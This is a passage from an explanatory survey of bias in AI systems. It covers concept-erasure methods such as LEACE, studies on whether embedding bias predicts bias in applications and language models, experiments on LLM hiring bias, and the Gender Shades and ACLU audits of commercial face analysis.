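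The 35 rounds were also unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) obtained similar protection by removing a single direction, the difference between the average male vector and the average female vector, and this changed the nearest neighbours less. *LEACE* (2023) explained why one direction is enough by proving that a linear classifier can learn nothing about gender if and only if the two groups have the same average vector. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. If the two average vectors are equal, both groups get the same average score, and under the usual measures of error the classifier cannot do better than giving every vector the same score.

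LEACE equalises the averages while changing the vectors as little as possible. For two groups, the formula is

x′ = x − W⁻¹ u [u · W(x − m)]

where m is the average of all the vectors and W is a whitening transformation, which rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. In the rescaled space, u is the direction from one group's average to the other's, with length 1. The method removes that direction and then undoes the rescaling.

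### What the guarantee leaves open

Suppose two female words have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two male words have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. A standard linear classifier trained on these words gives each one a 50% chance of being female. But multiplying each word's two numbers gives 1 for the female words and −1 for the male ones, so the product still identifies every word's gender. LEACE's guarantee also applies only to the data used to calculate the averages, and the averages for new words may differ slightly.

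Gender bias can also remain when the vectors are used in a classifier for another task. In a test on De-Arteaga's biographies, LEACE removed gender from BERT's vectors, and a classifier then predicted each person's profession. The gap between women's and men's true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the altered vectors, the gap rose again to 0.158. This does not contradict the theorem, because LEACE equalises the average vectors for all women and all men in the collection, whereas the gap compares women and men within one profession.

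In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that these two goals conflict. Suppose 80% of the women in a collection are nurses and 20% are surgeons, and the reverse is true for men. Take any score that a linear classifier could calculate from the vectors, and suppose that women and men in the same profession have the same average score, a for nurses and b for surgeons. The average is then 0.8a + 0.2b for women and 0.2a + 0.8b for men. These are equal only if a = b, in which case a linear classifier cannot use the score to distinguish nurses from surgeons. Whenever gender and profession are linked, a correction must therefore leave gender detectable in the whole collection, leave it detectable within professions, or remove the linear information about profession.

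He and colleagues worked with images rather than words. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with a collapsed lung were much more likely to have a chest tube. After LEACE removed information about the tube from the vectors, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Their variant instead equalises the averages within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the accuracy in detecting collapsed lungs that was lost with LEACE, without making the tube meaningfully easier to detect within each diagnosis.

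### Erasure against nonlinear classifiers

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described protection against nonlinear classifiers as largely an open problem. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier methods on BERT vectors and found that even the best left gender or race detectable at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their method, Obliviator, repeatedly reshapes the vectors to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only when the vectors contain no information about gender. It reduced the accuracy of nonlinear classifiers to about chance, with some loss of accuracy on the main task. The loss was smaller for vectors from more capable models, and for the largest model tested it was mild when the method could also use the profession labels.

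The method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) removes gender while losing less other information than earlier methods. It converts each vector into a new one, then rebuilds the original from the new vector and a gender label. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises any dependence between the new vector and gender. Because the label supplies the gender, the new vector only needs to hold the remaining information. On the biographies, when gender could be predicted from the new vectors with about 56% accuracy, close to chance, a classifier could still identify 74% of professions. At the same level of erasure, the figure for Obliviator was 61% with profession labels and 56% without them.

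Simai and colleagues also proved that their method would remove gender completely and preserve everything else, but only if the rebuilding is perfect and gender is statistically independent of everything else in the text. Biographies do not meet the second condition, because women and men are unevenly distributed across professions. The researchers call erasure "not a fairness guarantee" and warn that incomplete erasure can give a false sense of protection. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

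### Whether to erase gender at all

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend erring on the side of neutrality. For example, if someone searches for a computer science student among 127 university web pages that differ only in the students' names, an embedding that links computing with male names could rank John's page above Mary's. They answer the objection that one should correct society rather than its word vectors by arguing that software should at least not make existing bias worse. They concede that a link between *computer programmer* and *he* may be a useful statistic in some applications, but think the risk of amplifying stereotypes usually outweighs the benefit.

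Caliskan and colleagues warn that removing gender associations from embeddings discards true information about the world. In their results, the gender associations in web text closely tracked the share of women in each occupation. They would instead correct for prejudice when a system makes a decision. Zhao and colleagues wanted to reduce stereotypes but point out that gender information is essential in medicine and social science. As a compromise, they designed GN-GloVe to confine that information to one number in each word's vector, but Gonen and Goldberg's tests suggest that the other numbers still carry some of it.

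Researchers disagree about how much true information erasure destroys. Akbari and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy reflects associations a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the real world, because the loss shrinks with better models. A proof by He and colleagues limits that argument for linear methods, because the conflict they describe arises whenever gender and profession are linked in the data, however good the model is.

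The proof also supports correcting bias at the point of decision, because the right correction depends on the task, and the publisher of a general-purpose embedding cannot know what decisions people will use it for. An employer screening surgeons can compare how often the system misses qualified women and qualified men, then adjust the system. This works only if the employer has reliable gender labels and makes the comparison. An embedding published without correction passes its stereotypes on to every user who does not make such a comparison.

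## Whether embedding bias predicts the behaviour of applications and language models

A stereotyped word vector can affect a decision only through a program that uses it, and the program may have other information that outweighs the stereotype. Intrinsic measures of bias, such as WEAT, use only the vectors, while extrinsic measures compare how well a finished application works for different groups. Researchers who try to correct embeddings often assume that lowering an intrinsic score will make applications fairer.

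### How a stereotype becomes an error

Coreference resolution means finding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a test of coreference resolution with 3,160 sentences. Each sentence mentions two people by occupation and has a pronoun that refers to one of them. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" could grammatically be either person, and only knowledge of the world points to the physician. In "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", grammar alone shows that "him" is the physician, since a secretary talking to himself would require "himself".

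Each sentence also has a counterpart with a pronoun of the opposite gender and the same correct answer. US labour statistics, in which 38% of physicians and 95% of secretaries are women, determine which version fits the stereotype. A system passes the test if it is equally accurate on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences of both types.

Suppose a simple system gives each candidate points and picks the one with more. Knowledge of the world gives the physician 1 point, as the likelier person to need help. Gender gives 1.5 points to the occupation whose vector lies closer to the pronoun. Grammar, where it helps, gives 3 points. With these invented values, the results are:

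| Sentence | Physician | Secretary | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… because he was overwhelmed" | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 0 | Physician (right) |
| "… because she was overwhelmed" | 1 | 1.5 | Secretary (wrong) |
| "… and told her about a new patient" | 3 | 1.5 | Physician (right) |

The stereotype is equally strong in every row but causes an error only where the other evidence is weaker.

Zhao and colleagues tested three real systems. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of the system's links that are correct with the share of true links it finds:

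| System | No help from grammar: stereotypical, anti-stereotypical | Help from grammar: stereotypical, anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 76.0, 49.4 | 88.7, 75.2 |
| Statistical model with hand-designed features | 66.7, 56.0 | 73.0, 57.4 |
| Fixed rules | 76.7, 37.5 | 50.5, 29.2 |

The rule-based system had the largest gaps, although it uses lists of how often phrases occur in male and female contexts instead of embeddings. An application can therefore be biased without using embeddings.

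In the neural network, the vectors did contribute to the gaps. After the researchers replaced people's names with neutral codes, the gaps were 21.3 points when grammar gave no help and 16.1 when it did. Using hard-debiased GloVe vectors cut them to 7.9 and 0.9. Keeping the ordinary vectors but adding gender-swapped training text cut them to 5.9 and 2.8, and doing both cut them to 1.1 and 2.1. More than 80% of the people referred to with gendered pronouns in the original training text were male, and mentions of men were over twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title.

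The corrected vectors did not make the network better at the task. On sentences where grammar didn't help, its score rose from 51.2 to 59.3 for anti-stereotypical sentences but fell from 73.5 to 67.2 for stereotypical ones, because it relied less on stereotypes, which were right half the time. WinoBias also consists of deliberately hard cases, and on ordinary text, reversing everyone's gender lowered the network's score only from 66.4 to 65.9.

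### Varying the bias in the vectors

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues produced many versions of the same embeddings, some less biased than the original and some more. They used word2vec and fastText, a related method that builds each vector partly from fragments of the word's spelling. For some versions, they removed sentences from the corpus before training. Removing sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" lowers the bias, and removing ones such as "He was a talented housekeeper" raises it. For others, they moved the finished vectors, for example by pushing *housekeeper* away from *she*. For each version, they calculated WEAT scores, trained an application on the vectors and measured how much its results differed between groups.

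The applications were coreference resolution in English, tested with WinoBias, and hate speech detection in English and Spanish. In coreference resolution, WEAT and application bias had a moderate positive correlation for word2vec embeddings but no significant correlation for fastText embeddings. In English hate speech detection, they had no overall relationship. For gender bias in Spanish, none of the correlations were positive and one was negative.

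Even the unaltered embeddings gave conflicting results. The researchers trained fastText and word2vec on the same English tweets and used each in a hate speech detector. The fastText detector was 10 points more precise for tweets aimed at men than for those aimed at women, meaning that a larger share of the tweets it flagged were hate speech. The word2vec detector was 4 points less precise for tweets aimed at men. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that developers should test applications directly and not rely on WEAT to measure progress.

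Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two kinds of measure had covered different stereotypes. The WEAT lists were about careers and family or about school subjects, while WinoBias is about occupations. They repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings and added lists drawn from the test data of each application. For gender, the correlations were:

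| Words used for WEAT | Correlation with WinoBias gap | Correlation with hate speech gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lists matched to the application | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Original WEAT lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

WEAT can therefore predict application bias when it measures the same words that the application has to link. But Katô and Miyao also used the matched lists to decide which vectors to move, so the correlation is high partly because moving *secretary* towards *he* changes how a system handles *secretary*. A gap of about 10 points remained on WinoBias even when the WEAT score was zero.

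Matching the lists did not help with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech, so the result depends on much more than the association between two words. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that results for contextual models also depend on the data. A strong correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic bias disappeared when the researchers measured intrinsic bias on WinoBias instead of on the application's own test data.

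### Association tests for contextual models

WEAT needs one fixed vector per word, which contextual models do not provide. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, therefore put the words into plain sentences such as "This is Katie" and compared the vectors of whole sentences. They called this the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) and applied it to seven models. These are the effect sizes for five of them:

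| Model | Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | Male and female names, career and family |
|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe vectors | 1.56 | 1.74 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| GPT | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| BERT | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| ELMo | 0.42 | −0.38 |

The last three results for names were not statistically significant, possibly because the test is less sensitive in these newer models rather than because the models are less biased. The same models also had weaker scores for flowers, an association that nobody had tried to remove. When May and colleagues gave BERT single words instead of sentences, even the flower result was not significant.

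The results were also inconsistent. Mathematics and science should have similar gender associations when compared with the arts, but in BERT the p-value was 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science, while in GPT it was 0.89 and 0.0001. May and colleagues concluded that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show its absence, and that cosine similarity may not suit such models. One reason to doubt cosine similarity is that the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, as Ono and colleagues later measured in GPT-2.

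*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared bias measured in the representations of 19 contextual language models with bias measured in applications of those models. The two measures did not necessarily correlate, even after adjustments for mismatched measures and noisy test data.

Context should at least be able to override a stereotype in a contextual vector. Klein and colleagues tested this with a Dutch BERT model they had trained on 508 books containing about 26 million words. They trained a linear classifier to separate the vectors of male words such as *man* from those of female words such as *vrouw* (woman), then used it to classify the profession's vector in 5,148 short sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). The classification matched the subject's gender in 82.5% of stereotypical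 sentences but only 43.7% of anti-stereotypical ones.

Dutch has specifically female forms of some job titles, such as *verpleegster* for a female nurse. With these forms, the vector was usually on the female side, even for male-dominated professions (83%). With ordinary titles, which can refer to anyone, the subject of the sentence made almost no difference. The reported accuracies imply these shares of vectors on the male side:

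| Profession, with ordinary title | Subject is a man | Subject is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | 93% | 91% |
| Mostly women | 40% | 40% |

The model is small and was trained on little text, so larger models may use context better. The classifier also examines only one direction, so it could miss information about the subject's gender elsewhere in the vector. Klein and colleagues did not test whether the model would make mistakes in an application, such as a translation program.

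### After fine-tuning or prompting

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained language model for a task by training it further on examples of that task. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested how much of the model's original bias remains after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to identify occupations from De-Arteaga's biographies and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia.

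For the biographies, they measured how strongly the pretrained model associated each occupation with *she* or *he*. After fine-tuning, they compared the model's true positive rates for women and men in that occupation. The two measures had a correlation of 0.43 across occupations. For toxic comments, the rate of false alarms had a correlation of 0.59 with the negative associations of words such as *gay* or *Muslim*.

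These correlations do not show that the bias passed from one stage to the next, because the web text used for pretraining and the examples used for fine-tuning may contain the same stereotypes. Steed and colleagues therefore removed gender directions from the pretrained model's embeddings, in some cases exaggerating the correction 50 times, and fine-tuned the model again. Afterwards, the pattern of bias across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with the original pattern, and the model was still 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon's occupation correctly if the surgeon was male rather than female. Even a model that started from random weights instead of pretrained ones produced much the same pattern for the biographies (0.93), though the similarity was weaker for toxic comments (0.64).

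Most of the bias therefore came from the fine-tuning examples. A 10% increase in the share of women among an occupation's biographies went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's true positive rate to men's. However, balancing the numbers of women and men in each occupation, which does not change what their biographies contain, left the pattern almost unchanged.

Users of chatbots usually prompt a model without retraining it. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four models on WinoBias, first using the probabilities the models gave to possible continuations of a text and then prompting them to choose an answer. They measured how much more often a model chose each occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. The correlation between this bias before and after prompting was at least 0.94 in every model.

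This does not contradict Steed's result, because prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, and Sivakumar and colleagues used the same sentences and measure both times. It does not support WEAT either, since they measured the probabilities of answers, not distances between vectors. A high correlation is also a poor guide to the amount of bias. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, a simple prompt reduced the average difference between male and female pronouns from 22% to 10%, but the occupations stayed in much the same order. When grammar determined the answer, the prompted model was right in 99% of stereotypical sentences and 97% of anti-stereotypical ones.

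Newer models thus make few mistakes when the text gives a clear answer, but stereotypes can still determine their answers when it does not. Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found the same in German with eight fairly small models. One question describes a man and a woman who have both missed a lot of work and asks whose job is suffering because of family obligations. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the text. On such questions, accuracy ranged from 35% to 93%, and all the models gave stereotypical answers more often than anti-stereotypical ones. Bias decreased when the researchers added the missing information.

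### When the vectors rank the candidates

A hiring system could convert a job description and each CV into vectors, then rank the CVs by their cosine similarity to the job description. Such a system would use the embeddings without any later training that might dilute their associations.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) simulated candidate screening with more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions across nine occupations. They added names typical of Black and White women and men to the CVs, then compared how often each group reached the top of the ranking. The embedding models favoured White names by a statistically significant margin in 85.1% of tests and female names in 11.1%. Black men fared worst. These percentages count the tests with a significant difference and do not measure how large an advantage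 White candidates had.

### Explicit answers and implicit associations

Chatbots go through additional training that discourages openly prejudiced answers. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether stereotypes remain in less direct tasks. They adapted the Implicit Association Test by asking a model to pair words for two groups, such as women's and men's names, with words from two categories, such as home and office. They also had the model choose between two people for different roles. These tests need only the model's answers, so researchers can use them on commercial models whose vectors are not public.

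Bai and colleagues found widespread stereotypes in eight models that appeared unbiased on standard tests, including links between men and science and between race and criminality. They had the models choose between two people because psychological research suggests that comparisons reveal implicit bias better than separate ratings. But a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a consistent pattern, and an employer's software might instead rate each applicant separately.

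A model can also introduce a stereotype when it writes a CV. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, as well as language models trained on web text. Women appeared younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. ChatGPT described women as younger and less experienced when it wrote CVs, and gave higher ratings to older men when it evaluated CVs.

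### Hiring experiments that favour women and Black candidates

Other experiments have found the opposite preference when only the name on the CV changes. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models with about 6,000 real US job postings. For each posting, they created pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. They presented one candidate at a time and asked the model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would invite that person to a telephone interview. They ran a similar comparison between male and female names on 13 of the models.

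GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited only the White candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment had found among large US employers. The model also favoured men by 1.92 points. None of the models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White or male names:

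| Model | Race gap, in percentage points | Gender gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for male names |
| Largest reversal on race: Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 3.01 for Black names | – |
| Largest reversal on gender: Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | No significant gap | 5.80 for female names |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | No significant gap | No significant gap |

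Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, also found preferences for Black and female candidates in both commercial and open models. Simple instructions not to discriminate had worked in earlier, simplified tests. But when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company or a rule to accept only the top 10% of applicants, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups.

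Karvonen and Marks then identified directions for race and gender in the numbers that the open models calculate while processing a CV, and neutralised those components as the models ran. This usually reduced the difference to less than 1% and always to less than 2.5%. The method resembles hard debiasing, which left enough information in word vectors to recover their old gender labels. But Karvonen and Marks judged success by the models' decisions, and a model can treat candidates equally even if their gender could still be worked out from its internal numbers. An employer using a commercial chatbot cannot apply the correction, because it requires access to those numbers.

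The preference also appears outside hiring. *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text* (2024) found that models favoured women, and Black and Asian people, in longer pieces of writing. Instructions against bias reduced this preference but did not remove it.

### Why the directions differ

Training after pretraining may account for part of the difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that companies first corrected the prejudices their models had learned from web text, then overcorrected, and later came closer to neutrality. Models that favoured Black names also tended to favour female names, which fits this explanation. But the researchers had only one model from before 2024 and did not test any model both before and after this training. Embedding models for ranking documents may keep more of the original associations because their developers train them to match texts and pay less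 attention to how they treat people.

The bias a test finds also depends on the task. A model could favour a woman's name when choosing between two otherwise identical CVs and still list less experience for women when it writes the CVs itself. Gao's experiment would detect only the preference, and Guilbeault's CV-writing test would detect only the difference in experience.

The result can even change from one CV to the next. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared the same CVs with and without names. A Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant for a fraud-related job lower when the CV had a name, whether male or female. A Claude model scored a well-qualified human resources applicant higher with a name of either gender, while a DeepSeek model did so only with female names. A test that only compared female names with male names would miss most of these effects.

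In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, published in September 2026, six models played job seekers and rated their interest in job advertisements from 1 to 10. When the wording indirectly signalled exclusion, Black personas gave the lowest ratings, about 6.8 for both women and men. Gender differences within each racial group were at most 0.16 points. Because the ratings describe an applicant's interest and not an employer's choice, they are not directly comparable with Gao's result on race, which they appear to reverse. A low rating could be a reasonable prediction that such wording would discourage Black applicants.

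Names can affect a model's decisions even when the average gap is zero, because preferences in opposite directions cancel out. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 of Gao's 24,024 pairs, or 15%, although its average race gap was 3 points. In every model from 2024 or later, including those with no significant gap, changing the name alone reversed the decision in at least 547 pairs.

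## Public audits of commercial face analysis, 2018 to 2020

An average error rate can also hide how badly a face analysis product works for one group of people. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru looked for such groups by comparing error rates across combinations of skin type and gender. They tested gender classification, not the recognition of individuals.

### Portraits of parliamentarians

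The test collections available at the time contained few dark-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the skin type of each person in two of these collections, using one photograph per person. People with lighter skin (Fitzpatrick types I to III) made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government collection designed to be geographically diverse, and 86.2% of Adience, which is used to test gender and age classification. In IJB-A, 22 of the 500 people (4.4%) were women with darker skin (types IV to VI).

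The researchers therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Governments publish these portraits under permissive licences. The six parliaments had high shares of women, and the African and Nordic populations lie towards opposite ends of the skin type scale.

Three people, including the two researchers, labelled gender and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. A label based on a photograph can easily be off by one type, so the researchers merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker". The finished collection was 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

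### One accuracy figure for four groups

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese service. They included Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries tended to work better on their own populations. These are the percentages of each group that the products misclassified:

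| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

(The paper defines its error rate as 1 minus the positive predictive value, which would normally mean the share of "woman" or "man" labels that were wrong. But the group figures add up to the overall ones only if they are shares of each group misclassified.)

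Microsoft's product was right 93.7% of the time but wrong for one in five darker-skinned women. Breakdowns by gender or skin type alone also understate the error rate for this group, since the rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people. Across the three products, darker-skinned women accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors.

The overall figure also depends on who is in the test. It is an average of the group error rates, weighted by each group's share of the collection. For Microsoft, the calculation is

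0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 = 6.3

With the mix of people in IJB-A, the same group error rates give

0.044 × 20.8 + 0.160 × 6.0 + 0.202 × 1.7 + 0.594 × 0.0 = 2.2

The product would then appear to be 97.8% accurate, although it would work no better for anyone.

Poor photographs could have caused some of the errors, because the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than those from the other countries. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose 437 portraits were consistent and included both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and made no errors on the other South African portraits. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so the error rate for that group is imprecise, but the results for darker-skinned women and darker-skinned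 men are based on more than 150 people each. The researchers expected higher error rates on everyday photographs, since official portraits are easier to classify.

### The follow-up audit

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, about two months before publication. All three released new versions within 190 days, IBM being the first. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the new versions on the same portraits in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company:

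| Product | Darker women, 2017 (% wrong) | Darker women, 2018 (% wrong) | Everyone, 2018 (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | – | 22.5 | 6.6 |
| Amazon | – | 31.4 | 8.7 |

Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate in every product. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men, and their results resembled those of the other companies a year earlier.

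The audit probably prompted some of the improvement, because IBM and Microsoft both mentioned it when they announced their new versions. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we cannot compare how much the audited and unaudited companies improved. Raji and Buolamwini also caution that the new versions may do less well on other photographs. The researchers had not given the companies the portraits, but *Gender Shades* contained enough information for a company to recreate the collection and tune its product to those portraits.

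IBM ran its own version of the audit and reported a much lower error rate for darker-skinned women, 3.46%. Raji and Buolamwini found that IBM had counted only results with a confidence score above 99%. Excluding lower-confidence results makes a product look more accurate, particularly for groups that often receive lower scores. In the original audit, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women.

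Amazon disputed the follow-up in early 2019. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services, objected that gender classification and face recognition are separate features with different technology and training data. Errors in one cannot measure errors in the other, but that does not make the gender classifier more accurate. Wood also said the researchers had tested an outdated version. Amazon tested a newer version on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. His post gives no error rates and no separate results for women, so it does not show how the new version performed on the group with the most errors.

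### Skin tone, hair and make-up

A high error rate among darker-skinned women does not prove that skin tone causes the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru had suggested that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training photographs. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues tested this idea in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018). Most of them worked at IBM, one of the audited companies. They assembled a close copy of the parliamentary collection, containing 1,204 portraits, and found that IBM's product misclassified 17.5% of the dark-skinned women in it. This is almost the same rate Raji and Buolamwini measured, and about five times the rate IBM had reported.

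To isolate the effect of skin tone, the researchers changed it and left the rest of the face alone. They separated each picture into brightness and colour and found that light and dark skin differed almost entirely in brightness. They lightened the skin in pictures of dark-skinned women in two ways. The simpler method changed the brightness by a fixed amount. The other, called optimal transport, gave the skin the same range of brightness as a lighter person's while altering the picture as little as possible. Its results looked more realistic.

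Muthukumar and colleagues altered the skin tone in photos of women using two methods, a simple one and optimal transport, and ran the photos through IBM's product, which scores each face from 0 (female) to 1 (male). Lightening the skin changed the score by no more than 0.1 for 86.6% of dark-skinned women with the simple method and for 76.6% with optimal transport. Of 212 dark-skinned women, the product classified 5 correctly only after simple lightening and 9 only after optimal transport. Darkening the skin of 296 light-skinned women caused no new errors with the simple method and 2 with optimal transport. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect.

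Their results suggest that skin tone may explain some of the errors, though most remained after lightening. Nine women are only 4% of the 212 but about a quarter of those the product had misclassified. With optimal transport, the average score also moved slightly but significantly towards female.

Hair length was another possible cause, since 72% of the dark-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46% of the light-skinned women. IBM's accuracy varied with both hair length and skin type:

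| | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

The researchers then cropped the pictures to exclude hair and trained new classifiers for them, but the gap remained. One classifier was right for 66.3% of dark-skinned women and 80.6% of light-skinned women. A more modern one was right for around 80% of dark-skinned women and over 95% of light-skinned women. The researchers took this as evidence that hair length is not the cause. The results show that a gap can arise when hair is cropped out, but IBM's own product analyzed pictures that included hair and may have relied on it.

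Finally, the researchers looked for the smallest part of each picture from which a classifier still gave the same answer. For women, this was usually the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible make-up, and for men the nose and forehead. The researchers suggest that the classifier learned a stereotype from its training pictures of celebrities, and that this stereotype transfers poorly to women of African descent because their lips and cheekbones differ on average from those of European women. This evidence is weaker than that from the lightening test, because the researchers couldn't inspect the inner workings of IBM's product and had to examine a simpler classifier of their own. They also did not measure how much of the gap these features explain. For face recognition too, it is still unclear which aspects of appearance cause the differences in accuracy, according to the Federation of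 American Scientists.

### Members of Congress and arrest photographs

In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, tested Amazon Rekognition. Unlike the *Gender Shades* audits, the test involved identifying individuals, a task closer to police work. The ACLU used the software to build a database of 25,000 arrest photographs and searched it for every member of Congress (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). The test cost $12.33.

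Rekognition falsely matched 28 of the 535 members of Congress, or about 5%, to people in the arrest photographs. The searches made over 13 million comparisons in total, so if each of the 28 had one false match, only about one comparison in 480,000 was wrong.

Nearly 40% of the falsely matched members were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. That works out to a false match for about 10% of members of colour, compared with 4% of White members. If all members had been equally likely to be falsely matched, a share this high would occur about 1.5% of the time. Gizmodo's *Amazon Accidentally Makes Rock-Solid Case for Not Giving Its Face Recognition Tech* gives 39% as the error rate for non-white members, but 39% is their share of the false matches.

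Amazon objected mainly that the ACLU had used the default confidence setting of 80%. A spokesperson said in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) that this setting was acceptable for pictures of hot dogs or chairs, but that the company advised police to use at least 95%. Wood then recommended 99% in a blog post. He reported that Amazon had repeated the test at that setting, with a database 30 times larger, and found no false matches. According to extracts in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), police almost always used the software to narrow down a list for a person to review.

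The ACLU replied that Amazon itself had chosen the 80% threshold. The company did not ask customers what they were using Rekognition for, and its website showed the same setting in an example of verifying people by their faces. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* also cites instructions for searching arrest photographs that Amazon and the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, had published in 2017. The instructions set the threshold at 85%.

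The sheriff's office used no threshold, a spokesperson confirmed in a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Its system listed the most similar faces, however low their scores, according to POGO's *About-Face*. Amazon's figure of zero false matches therefore does not apply to how this customer used the product. In 2019 the ACLU repeated its test at the default setting, and Rekognition matched 26 of 120 California legislators to arrest photographs, according to Biometric Update's *ACLU calls out Amazon biometrics in fight to ban facial recognition*.

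Wood also argued that the arrest photographs might have been unrepresentative and skewed the results. An unrepresentative database could explain a racial gap even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. Suppose false matches occur only between people of the same race, at a rate of 4 per million comparisons for each race. If the database holds 15,000 Black people and 10,000 White people, about 6% of searches for Black members will return a false match, and about 4% of those for White members. The ACLU did not publish the racial make-up of its database, so its test cannot separate this effect from a difference in the software's accuracy. But Gizmodo points out that police databases also over-represent darker-skinned people, so their searches would have the same problem.

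### Sales to police after June 2020

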